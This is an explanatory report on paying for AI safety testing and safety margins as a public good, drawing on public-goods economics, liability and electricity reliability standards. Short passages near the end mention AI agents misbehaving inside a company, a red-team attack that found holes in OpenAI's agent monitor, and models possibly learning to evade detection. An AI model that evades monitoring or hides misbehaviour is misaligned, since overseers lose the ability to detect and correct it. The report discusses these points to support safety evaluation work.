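# Paying for AI safety testing and safety margins as a public good

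## What is being bought and why markets supply too little of it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a model is released, they or outside specialists can run safety evaluations, which are structured tests or reviews of what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and how well its safeguards and its developer's procedures work. A developer can also build in a safety margin, which is the gap between the level of risk its safeguards have been shown to handle and the level the model is likely to present.

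Safety testing and safety margins cost money, and much of the protection goes to people who never paid for it. Economic theory predicts that private markets will supply too little of such protection. Governments have long paid to make up the shortfall in fields such as flood defence and disease surveillance. In AI, the buyer could be a government, a regulator or a large customer. It first has to identify which product the market is failing to supply.

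### Five things a buyer can pay for

The smallest purchase is a single evaluation. A health ministry might pay a laboratory to find out whether one new model gives useful help to someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. The resulting report describes the model on one date and begins to go out of date when the developer next updates the model.

A test method lasts longer. It consists of the tasks, the software that runs them, the scoring rules and an explanation of what score should cause concern. Once the laboratory has built the method for the virus question, another competent team can run it on next year's models at a fraction of the original cost.

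Evaluation capacity means the staff, computing power, test suites, secure facilities and model access needed to test models on request. A ministry that keeps a dozen biologists and engineers on retainer, with access agreements already signed, has to pay them even when there is little to test. But testing can then start the day a developer finishes a model, instead of after half a year of hiring and negotiation.

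A buyer can also pay for the developer's safeguards. Suppose a determined attacker would probably spend 100 hours trying to extract virus instructions from a model, and the safeguards have withstood 300 hours of expert attack. By this crude measure, the safety margin is 200 hours. Safety-margin capacity is what the developer holds beyond present needs in case the model turns out to be more capable than forecast. It consists of a second monitoring system, reviewers on call and the computers to run both, all idle until they are needed.

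### Which of these are public goods

A public good is non-rival and non-excludable, two properties that largely determine whether a private seller can recover the cost of a product. A good is non-rival if one person's use leaves no less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's definition, in which consumption of such a good "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". A good is non-excludable if the seller cannot practically keep people who don't pay from benefiting.

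*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives international examples of each combination of rivalry and excludability. An oil reserve is a private good, both rival and excludable. A satellite network is a club good, because many can use it at once but the operator can shut out non-subscribers. Ocean fish are a common good, because anyone can catch them but each catch leaves fewer. A stable climate is a public good, neither rival nor excludable.

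| Purchase | Does one use leave less for others? | Can the seller exclude non-payers? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single evaluation, confidential report | No | Yes | Club good |
| Test method, published | No | No | Close to a pure public good |
| Evaluation capacity | Yes, a team can test only so many models at once | Yes | Private good whose findings may be public |
| Safety margin on one model | Customers buy access; outsiders share the protection | Customers yes, outsiders no | Private product with benefits to outsiders |
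| Reserve safety-margin capacity | Yes for the staff and computers, no for the protection | Outsiders no | As above, but useful only if risk exceeds the forecast |

Publishing an item moves it from one row to another. If the ministry releases its confidential report, anyone can read it and the laboratory can no longer charge a second reader. Friedman (2025) similarly argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that firms struggle to profit from alignment tools (software that detects or constrains dangerous AI behaviour) because others can copy or reverse-engineer the tools once they are released. A published test method is not quite a pure public good, because developers can train their models on the published questions, which makes a good score less informative.

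The inputs (computing power, research funding and specialised talent) are rival and excludable, as Blomquist and colleagues note, even where the knowledge they produce is open to all. A government that wants a free, published test still has to hire the people who write it, often in competition with the developers.

The fourth and fifth rows involve an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction. The developer and its customers agree on a price, but the person who might catch the virus has no say in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the less catastrophic example of AI being used to create sexual images of someone without their consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that does not appear in the developer's accounts. The report adds that incentives to prevent harm are even weaker when the harm is diffuse, delayed or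 hard to trace to its source.

### When a test is worth its price

For a private good, each buyer compares the price with the value to himself. A public good needs a different rule, because a single unit serves everybody at the same time. Samuelson's condition states that the efficient amount is the one at which the beneficiaries' marginal values, added together, equal the marginal cost:

MV₁ + MV₂ + … + MVₙ = MC

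*Public Goods and Private Goods*, a set of economics lecture notes, gives the example of two flatmates choosing how large a flat to rent. If the sum of what each would pay for an extra square foot exceeds the rent on it, both can gain by taking a larger flat and splitting the cost suitably. If the sum is less than the rent, both can gain from a smaller flat. When the two are equal, no such improvement is left.

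The same notes give an example of how large the shortfall can be. Two people each value an amount Y of the public good at √Y, and each unit costs 1. Together they should buy 1 unit, but either one, spending only for himself, would stop at a quarter of a unit. Extending the arithmetic to five such people raises the efficient amount to 6.25 units, while a lone buyer still stops at a quarter. The exact ratio depends on the square root, but a lone buyer would still buy too little if people valued the good differently.

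Many purchases of testing are all-or-nothing, and for these the rule is simpler. A test is worth buying if the total that everyone would pay for it exceeds its cost. Suppose five governments each value a $10 million test at $4 million. Any one of them that bought it alone would lose $6 million, so none does. Yet the test is worth $20 million to the five together, and if each paid $2 million, each would have a net gain of $2 million.

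The five governments will sometimes agree to share the cost of the test. But three of them are enough to fund it, at $3.33 million each, and the two who stay out each get $4 million of value without paying, so every government would prefer to be one of those two. If a government's share of the bill depends on what it says the test is worth to it, it also has a reason to understate that value. One solution is for the laboratory to keep the report confidential and sell it to each of the five for $2 million, which would recover its costs. A sixth government, which values the report at $500,000, would then go without it, even though letting it read the report would cost nothing.

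### When safety depends on several developers

A single payment creates the five governments' test, but safety often depends on what many parties do at once, and the way their efforts combine affects who contributes too little. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules. Under total effort, the amount of the public good is the sum of everyone's contributions; under weakest link, it is the smallest contribution; and under best shot, it is the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates them with a city's defence, which may depend on the combined labour of all the builders of one wall, the height of that wall at its lowest point, or the height of the highest of several walls.

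In Varian's model, each party i chooses an effort xᵢ, which costs it cᵢ per unit. The system works with probability P(F), where F is the sum, minimum or maximum of the efforts, and a working system is worth vᵢ to that party. Each party therefore maximises P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ. When F is the sum, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies all the effort and the rest contribute nothing. If the parties are identical, total effort stays the same as more join, although the efficient total rises. If the parties move in sequence, one that values the outcome highly can sometimes commit early to doing nothing, which leaves the work to a party that values the outcome less and will supply less effort.

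Test methods are a best-shot good, meaning that their value depends mostly on the best one. If ten teams each write a test of whether an AI model helps with viruses, evaluators will mostly use the best test, and the other nine will add little. Hirshleifer found that under-provision is worse for best-shot goods than for total-effort goods, which depend on the sum of everyone's effort. In Varian's simpler model, where each unit of effort costs the same, under-provision is equally bad for both. Either way, a buyer does better to fund a few strong attempts and publish the best than to spread small grants widely. The search for flaws in a particular AI model is closer to a total-effort good, since different testers find different failures.

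The weakest-link rule applies when the least careful developer can cause a catastrophe. If any one of five developers can release a model that helps to start an epidemic, excellent safeguards at the other four won't prevent it. Hirshleifer found that under-provision is milder under this rule, and Varian showed that parties choose exactly the efficient effort when they are identical, because none gains by doing less than the others.

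Two features of the AI case remove most of that reassurance. First, developers differ, and in Varian's model the efficient effort depends on their average cost of effort while the actual effort depends on the highest. As more developers join, the highest cost tends to rise, so the system becomes less reliable. Second, the model counts only the parties who exert effort, whereas an epidemic also harms bystanders. If each of n identical developers has a stake of 1 and a cost of 1 per unit of effort, and bystanders have a combined stake of B, the developers stop where P′(x) = 1. The efficient point is where (n + B)P′(x) = n, which for five developers and a bystander stake of 45 means P′(x) = 0.1. Because each further unit of effort adds less reliability, reaching that point takes much more effort.

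A buyer who pays the most careful developer to widen its safety margin does nothing to prevent this sort of catastrophe unless the money also changes what the least careful developer does.

In experiments, people free-ride less than the standard theory predicts. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, had participants contribute in turn under each of the three rules. The results strongly confirmed the predicted order, with the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. This suggests that voluntary contributions will do worst for test methods, which are the easiest item to share.

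### The same problem between countries

Blomquist and colleagues apply the three rules to states. Shared standards for safety assessment need cumulative effort from many countries, as the control of ozone-depleting aerosols did. Without broad participation, developers may move to places with lighter regulation. Basic monitoring follows the weakest-link rule because unsafe development anywhere can endanger everyone, much as a disease outbreak can. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, is a candidate for the best-shot rule because countries could concentrate their resources and then distribute the result.

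They also borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a privileged group, which is one or more parties that gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. In the earlier example, a government that valued the test at $12 million would buy it alone. Similarly, a great power might set and enforce safety standards for its own reasons, and everyone else would benefit. They warn, though, that such uncoordinated action can also feed a race between rivals.

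The paper expresses reservations about the label "global public good" and offers a research agenda rather than policy proposals. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and states able to act may feel less responsible. Some safety work also advances capabilities. For instance, better tools for understanding a model's internal workings may improve oversight but also make riskier applications possible, so states may refuse to share them. Safety requirements may slow poorer countries' access to a technology they did little to make dangerous. Companies may also invest less in advances if they expect to bear the cost and share the results.

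The worry about capabilities applies less to most of the purchases described here than to safety research in general. The paper lists testing protocols, monitoring tools and incident procedures as work that can be separated from capability gains, but excludes evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning. The worry about responsibility is more serious for a public buyer, but it rests on a confusion the buyer can avoid. Calling something a public good describes who benefits, not who should pay. Clean air is a public good even where the polluter pays for the filters.

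### What developers gain from safer products

One objection is that unsafe products sell badly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to present invented claims as fact. Hallucination slows adoption in finance and other high-stakes work, so a firm that fixed it would gain a large advantage. Trout expects competition to produce considerable investment in preventing frequent accidents that hurt paying customers. How much customers will pay for safety depends on the contracts they sign.

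*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the mechanism in a supply chain where one developer provides a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The developer first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains over fees with each agency. The agencies then add their own safety training before competing for sales. Accidents cost the agencies money, and more training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

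The agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency that lowers its costs also takes business from its rivals. The developer is best placed to improve the shared model, but it may invest too little even though safety pays in this setting. Its training helps every agency at once, and the fees it can negotiate recover only part of what that training is worth. In Tsoy's analysis, a legal minimum raises safety investment, though a strict one cuts profits and might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors such as toxicity and bad advice, not catastrophes.

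That restriction matters because the commercial case is weakest for catastrophes. Trout argues that precautions against a rare and uncertain disaster give a firm no dependable edge over its competitors, and that the payoff comes too late for a start-up under pressure to increase revenue. He cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the conclusion that markets need help, but his argument does not depend on his position.

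Developers have some reason to be careful because a disaster might also destroy their own profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies when this is enough to make profit-maximising firms slow down without government intervention. In its model, a safety threshold, such as the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate, and firms that push capabilities beyond it risk a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Racing remains an equilibrium even when the threshold rises almost as fast as firms can develop capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies three obstacles to slowing down: the discounting of future profits, the risk that each firm imposes on others, and the contest to arrive first. Paying for safety testing acts most directly on the risk imposed on others. A firm that is impatient, or that expects the winner to take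 most of the market, may keep racing even after someone else has paid for its tests.

### Where liability stops

Courts can also make a firm pay for the harm it causes others. If a developer must compensate everyone its model harms, it has a reason to spend on prevention up to the efficient level. Varian proves a version of this for the total effort case, where safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. If the party with the lowest cost of prevention is liable for the others' losses, it will choose the efficient effort. In the weakest link case, where safety depends on whoever makes the least effort, making a party pay regardless of fault is not enough in general. The court has to set a standard of due care and charge those who fall below it. Both results assume that the liable party can pay.

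A firm cannot pay out more than it has, so its expected bill for an accident is the probability of the accident multiplied by the damage or by the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a developer has $50 billion and runs a 1% annual risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. Society's expected loss is $10 billion a year, but the firm's expected bill is only $0.5 billion. A precaution that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk would save society $5 billion a year and the firm $0.25 billion, so on these figures the firm would decline it. A precaution that cut the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion without changing the risk would save the firm nothing, because the damage would still exceed its assets.

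For scale, Friedman cites an estimated $16 trillion cost to the United States from the coronavirus pandemic and $125 billion from Hurricane Katrina. He concludes that no single AI firm could cover the cost of a sufficiently large catastrophe, and proposes that the other firms in the industry pay the rest.

Trout examined a far smaller bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using financial figures from 2025, he judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, several start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI's position was uncertain. To his surprise, he concluded that limited assets were not the industry's main distortion. The race for market share and the fact that safety research tends to benefit rivals seemed at least as important, and the textbook model ignores the future profits that a bankrupt firm would lose. The industry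 has grown quickly since, so some of the start-ups may now be able to pay.

The two authors disagree less than it seems, because $20 billion is a limit on insurance, not an estimate of what a catastrophe would cost. If a catastrophe caused losses on the scale of the pandemic, the victims would bear most of them even if the company responsible were one of the largest Trout discusses, with a market value in the low trillions of dollars.

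## How much safety to require

A government that wants to buy a safety margin has to state how large it should be. In older industries, regulators start from a reliability standard, a limit on how often, or with what probability, a system may fail. Engineers then work out how much equipment it takes to stay within that limit. Electricity planners have worked this way for more than sixty years and publish their calculations.

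### From a limit on shortages to a number of megawatts

Power stations break down, and planners can't forecast peak demand exactly. A grid therefore needs more generating capacity than the forecast peak. The reserve margin is this extra capacity as a percentage of the forecast peak. A grid with a forecast peak of 100 megawatts (MW) and 120 MW of capacity has a reserve margin of 20%.

Planners usually choose the margin by setting a limit on the loss-of-load expectation, the average number of days or hours per year in which supply falls short of demand. They simulate thousands of possible years with varying weather and breakdowns, and add capacity until the average drops to the limit. Across much of North America, the limit is one day in ten years, or 0.1 days a year.

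PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states and Washington, DC, publishes each step of the calculation. For the year starting in June 2028, its simulations show that meeting the one-in-ten standard takes a reserve margin of 20%. Because power stations are not always available, PJM (2026) counts each installed megawatt as 0.7834 of a dependable one on average, and multiplies: 1.2 × 0.7834 = 0.9401. PJM (2026) forecasts a peak of 165,953.5 MW, so it needs 156,012.9 MW of dependable capacity. (That is less than the peak because PJM credits each type of plant only with what one more megawatt of it would add in the riskiest hours.)

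The same standard can require very different reserve margins. According to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), the standard of one day in ten years required a margin of 14.7% for 2021/22 and 20% for 2028/29. The two requirements are not strictly comparable, because PJM changed how it rates power stations in the meantime. In July 2026, PJM secured only 14.7% for 2028/29, which left it 6,831 MW short. PJM says the shortage does not necessarily mean blackouts, but it does mean smaller reserves and more risk.

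The one-in-ten rule has a weak basis. Rocha Garrido (2022), in *Education*, a briefing for PJM's members, traces it to about 1960 and suggests that the limited computers of the time influenced the choice. PJM knows of no study that justifies the rule by comparing its costs and benefits. People also misread one day in ten years as 24 hours in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year. A day with a shortage usually has only a few short hours, and in PJM's simulations the rule works out at about 0.35 hours a year. The Southwest Power Pool, another US grid operator, had a target of 2.4 hours, nearly seven times as many. The Brattle Group's *Report by Brattle Economists Reveals Significant Variations in Resource Adequacy Requirements* finds that such differences in definition change the reserve margin by more than five percentage points.

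### Putting a price on a shortage

An economist would set the limit by asking when one more power station stops being worth its cost. Suppose a grid runs short for L hours a year. One extra kilowatt of capacity would supply one extra kilowatt-hour in each of those hours. If customers value a kilowatt-hour during a shortage at V, the extra kilowatt is worth L × V a year. If it costs C a year, the grid should keep adding capacity until L × V falls to C, which gives the rule

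L = C / V

C is the cost of new entry, the yearly revenue a new power station needs to break even. V is the value of lost load, the cost to customers of losing supply.

Britain derived its standard this way. The UK government's *Annex C* (2013) puts the cost of a new gas turbine at £47,180 per megawatt a year and the value of lost load at £16,950 per megawatt-hour. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 2.78 hours a year. *The Electricity Capacity Regulations 2014* set the standard at 3 hours a year.

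The inputs were much less certain than the result suggests. The value of lost load came from a survey that asked households and small businesses how much money they would accept in return for an outage. Asking what they would pay to avoid one produced lower values. The rule gives 0.90 hours with the government's lowest cost and highest value of lost load, and 6.43 hours with the highest cost and lowest value.

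Ministers and the grid operator have not kept to the 3-hour standard in practice either. They have consistently chosen more security than it implies, according to independent advisers in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026). In 2024 the operator recommended buying 6.8 gigawatts (GW) in the auction held a year ahead. The Panel of Technical Experts (2024) said this corresponded to about 0.1 hours a year on the central forecast. At the official cost of new entry, 0.1 hours would be optimal only if customers valued a megawatt-hour at about £472,000, or 28 times the surveyed figure.

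Part of the explanation is caution about the forecast. The operator uses a method called least-worst regret. For each amount it could buy, it estimates how much worse off the country would be in each of several scenarios than if it had bought the ideal amount for that scenario. It then chooses the amount with the smallest worst-case loss. In 2025 and 2026 it added a further allowance for risk, which accounts for 0.4 GW of the 5.0 GW target for 2027/28. The energy minister accepted that target in *Security of Electricity Supply* (Shanks 2026). The panel also points out that the operator has an incentive to buy too much, because a blackout would damage its reputation but it pays nothing for surplus power stations. The panel found no evidence that the operator had substantially exploited this position, but it wants the government to review the standard and its decade-old inputs.

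Stenclik (2024), in *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition*, recommends a division of labour that would limit this incentive. Grid operators would choose the metrics and do the modelling, while regulators would decide how much risk to accept, since that is a decision for society.

### What the limit counts

A limit on the number of days or hours with shortages does not limit how severe each shortage is. Stenclik gives the example of a grid that will run 14 megawatt-hours short however its operator uses its batteries. The operator can confine the shortage to 4 hours, with cuts of up to 4 MW, or spread it over 8 hours, with cuts of no more than 2 MW. An operator judged only on hours would choose the deeper cuts. The Texas Administrative Code therefore limits duration as well as frequency. It allows one shortage in ten years on average, and the longest expected shortage must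 last less than 12 hours.

Aviation regulators limit how likely each kind of failure can be, based on its severity. Under the FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), an "extremely improbable" failure is one that nobody expects to occur during the operating life of all aircraft of a type. Engineers usually take this to mean a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. According to European guidance, this figure came from the rate of serious accidents, which was about one per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each.

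The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has safety goals that limit the risk to people who live near a reactor. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of sudden accidental death, and operating the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer. Kadak (2008) converts these goals to yearly risks of 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million. Such risks are hard to calculate because they depend on the weather, the evacuation and much else outside the plant. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* explains that the NRC therefore also uses simpler targets, including a yearly probability of core damage below 1 in 10,000 for each reactor.

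| Field | Limit | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, much of North America | 0.1 a year | Days with any shortage |
| Electricity, Britain | 3 hours a year | Hours when the operator must take emergency measures, even if nobody loses power |
| Aviation | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | Each kind of catastrophic failure on one aircraft |
| Nuclear, effect on people | 5 in 10 million a year (accident), 2 in a million (cancer) | Added risk of death for an average person nearby |
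| Nuclear, condition of the plant | 1 in 10,000 a year | Core damage at one reactor, even if nobody is hurt |

The total risk also depends on how many units there are. A hundred reactors that each just met the core damage target would together have about one core damage accident a century.

### The numbers in AI safety frameworks

Developers of advanced AI mostly use capability thresholds to decide what safeguards a model needs. A capability threshold is an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that would make ordinary safeguards inadequate, so a model that reaches the threshold needs stronger ones. Because developers test only from time to time, and tests can miss some of a model's abilities, a developer may also leave a safety buffer by setting a warning line below the threshold.

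A limit on the probability of harm would be closer to the electricity standard. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest that such a limit could prohibit a model from raising the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider these limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend using the limits to set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds, much as PJM converts its one-day-in-ten-years standard into a requirement in megawatts.

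The developers' own documents contain few such numbers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI does not state what probability of severe harm would be low enough. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for warnings before a model reaches a critical capability level but gives no figure for how far below that level the warnings should come.

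Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) included a numerical buffer. It required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. It aimed for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase, so that a model that had just passed its tests should not reach the dangerous level before the next ones. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the sixfold figure is an example of a buffer, not a current commitment.

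The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires a safety margin. The margin has to allow for errors in the evaluations, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail. The code says the margin must be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The act doesn't set an acceptable probability for such an incident.

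### An economic rule for AI

The British reasoning also works for AI: add margin until the next unit costs as much as the expected harm it avoids. Let m be the margin, C(m) its yearly cost, p(m) the yearly probability of a catastrophe and D the damage. The total cost to society is C(m) + p(m)D, which is lowest where

C′(m) = −p′(m)D

In this invented example, a developer can buy safety margin in steps. Each step costs $20 million a year and halves the probability of a catastrophe that would cause $100 billion in damage. With no margin, the probability is 1% a year, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. The first step avoids $500 million of it, the second $250 million, and the fifth $31 million. A sixth would avoid only $16 million, less than its cost, so the developer should stop at five.

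The 1% is the least certain figure in the example. The table shows the best purchase if the true probability is ten times lower or higher.

| Yearly probability with no margin | Steps worth buying | Yearly cost | Probability that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | $40 million | 0.025% |
| 1% | 5 | $100 million | 0.031% |
| 10% | 8 | $160 million | 0.039% |

A tenfold error in estimating the model's initial danger changes the purchase by three steps but barely changes the remaining probability. If the developer could buy fractions of a step, the best remaining probability would be c/(kD), where c is the cost of a step and k is 0.69 for safeguards that halve the risk. This is 0.029%, or about 1 in 3,500 a year. Like Britain's 3 hours, it is a cost divided by a value, and it does not depend on how dangerous the model was initially. A regulator could therefore announce a tolerable probability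 before anyone agreed on how dangerous present models are, but it would still need an estimate of that danger to tell a developer how many steps to buy.

Underestimating the danger costs more than overestimating it. If the developer buys five steps, society loses $213 million a year compared with the best choice when the true starting probability is 10%, but only $38 million when it is 0.1%. A buyer who doesn't know which of the three probabilities is right could use the British operator's least-worst regret method, which here gives seven steps, two more than the central estimate does. On these figures, buying the two extra steps is reasonable given the uncertainty.

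### Where the comparison with electricity breaks down

AI safety margins have no common unit like the megawatt. A developer could express its margin in hours of expert attack, effective compute or test scores, and there is no agreed way to convert one into another. So even if each figure can be verified, a regulator cannot add up two developers' margins the way the grid operator PJM adds up the capacity of two power stations.

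Safeguards may also fail together. In the example, every step halves the risk, however many came before it. Suppose instead that a tenth of the original risk comes from an attack that defeats every safeguard of the same design. Five steps are still the best number to buy, but the remaining risk is 0.13% instead of 0.03%, and no number of further steps will bring it below 0.1%. For that, the developer would need a different kind of safeguard. Electricity planners have a similar problem, because a cold snap can disable many gas-fired power stations at once. Stenclik notes that traditional studies looked at coinciding but independent breakdowns, and that planners now worry more about stresses with a common cause.

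Different developers' models may share weaknesses too, if they are built with similar training data and similar filters. A limit for each developer therefore does not determine the total risk to the public. Ten developers that each met a limit of 0.03% would together present a yearly risk of about 0.3% if their failures were independent. If their failures were linked, catastrophes would be rarer, but several models could fail at once. The aviation regulators' approach of setting a total first and then dividing it suits this situation better than choosing each company's limit in isolation.

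No survey can settle the price of the harm as Britain's survey did for a blackout, and the justified safety margin depends heavily on the price chosen. The invented example justifies no margin if the damage is $1 billion, the level at which California's definition begins, but twelve steps if it is $16 trillion, the figure Friedman cites for the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States.

Finally, the required margin grows with the model's capability. In the example, every doubling of the danger without safeguards requires one more step. If new models doubled that danger each year, a developer that bought five steps and then stopped would see the remaining probability rise from 0.03% to 0.25% in three years. Offsetting each doubling could also cost more than one step did before, because a model that had learned to evade one monitoring system might evade a second of the same kind, which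 would then add almost no protection. A buyer should therefore fix the tolerable risk and recalculate the safeguards for each new model, as PJM recalculates its reserve margin for each year's auction.

### A rough number or a qualitative rule

A numerical standard for AI can be useful even if it is imprecise. Critics can argue that any figure would be arbitrary, and TIEC, which represents large industrial users of electricity in Texas, makes a similar complaint about the standard of one event in ten years. It argues that a reliability standard with no economic basis is "plucked out of thin air". But the Brattle Group's economists found that the total cost of an electricity system changes little over a wide range of reserve margins, so a planner who narrowly misses the best margin loses little. In the AI example, this holds only on the cautious side. If the central estimate is right, seven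 steps cost society $17 million a year more than the ideal five, while three cost $54 million more.

A numerical standard also makes departures from it visible. Britain's standard was 3 hours, so its advisers could tell ministers that they were buying more security than the standard required. If the regulations had asked for an "appropriate" supply, the advisers would have had nothing to compare the purchases with.

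Even regulators with long experience of numerical targets avoid them where they cannot estimate the probability. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the general analysis of failures, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate its probability. The FAA instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. It also forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer believes that failure to be. In its review of reactor safety policy, the NRC decided that its safety goals are "goals" and not limits. It also declined to make preventing severe core damage a separate safety goal, although its advisory committee had recommended a goal of 1 in 10,000 (NRC 2000).

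AI is more like the evacuation than the gas turbine, because nobody has a long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate p. A developer required to show a probability below 0.03% could probably find assumptions that produced one. For now, the binding requirements should be qualitative. No single safeguard's failure should be enough to allow a catastrophe, and the safeguards should withstand specified attacks. Stenclik similarly recommends stress tests for extreme weather whose probability planners cannot estimate.

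A regulator should still publish a tolerable probability as a goal, because someone has to decide how demanding those attacks will be. If the attacks last 300 hours, the regulator should be able to explain why 100 would leave too much risk and why 1,000 would cost more than it is worth. It should also set a date for revising the number, since Britain's 3-hour standard is still based on prices from 2013.

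## Measuring a safety margin

Once a buyer has decided how much safety to require, it has to check whether the developer has supplied it. A grid operator can test a power station by ordering it to run and metering its output. But no instrument measures a safety margin directly, so the buyer has to infer the margin from what it can observe.

| What the buyer observes | Example | What it can miss |
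|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money, staff and computing power devoted to safety | Whether the work reduced any risk |
| Procedures | Tests before release, monitoring of the model in use | Whether the procedures work |
| Test results | Hours of expert attack that the safeguards withstood | Whether the result holds in real use |
| Incidents in use | Confirmed cases of serious misuse | Harms that are rare or that nobody detected |

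Inputs such as safety staff are the easiest to count, but a developer can double its safety staff without making any model safer. Counting inputs is more useful when the buyer is paying for capacity. A ministry that keeps testers on call mainly wants to know that they exist and can start on time, which it can check with an unannounced drill.

Confirming that a developer has a procedure is also easier than finding out whether it works. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on a three-week attack on OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by AI agents inside the company. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, carried out the attack and found several new vulnerabilities. A buyer who only checked that OpenAI had a monitoring system would have missed them.

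The public wants to avoid incidents, but the worst are too rare for a count of them to measure safety. If the tolerable risk is 1 in 3,500 a year, as in the earlier example, a developer whose real risk was ten times higher would still have a 97% chance of getting through a decade without a catastrophe. Smaller incidents are more common, but a fall in their number could mean either that models are behaving better or that they have learned to evade detection. METR (2026) took some comfort from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model misbehaving openly enough for the company to catch it, and might worry more if later models were caught misbehaving much less often.

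### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work, spread over four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

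Outsiders couldn't see OpenAI's usage records, and even with them would have struggled to check the promise, because its wording was ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until a final burst. In the announcement, OpenAI also committed the computing power to alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power rose tenfold, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the new total.

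Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they described one team's allocation, which does not settle how much OpenAI spent on alignment as a whole.

A buyer could write a more precise promise that specifies the number of chip-hours, a quarterly schedule and which projects qualify, and lets an auditor read the usage logs. The auditor could then confirm that the developer had delivered the computing power, but not that the research had made any model safer.

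### What a clean test record can prove

Test results are closer to what the buyer wants, but a test without failures proves less than most people expect. Suppose a safeguard fails in a fraction p of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

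(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule to AI safety tests. Supporting a claim that a model fails at most once in 1,000 requests takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and once in 100,000 takes 299,572. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, contains 520. Refusing all of them supports a claim of at most about 1 failure in 174 requests, and a model that really failed once in 1,000 requests would still get a perfect score 59% of the time. The aviation standard of one failure in a billion would require about three billion runs without a failure, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026).

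If one of the n trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 takes about 474,000 trials instead of about 300,000.

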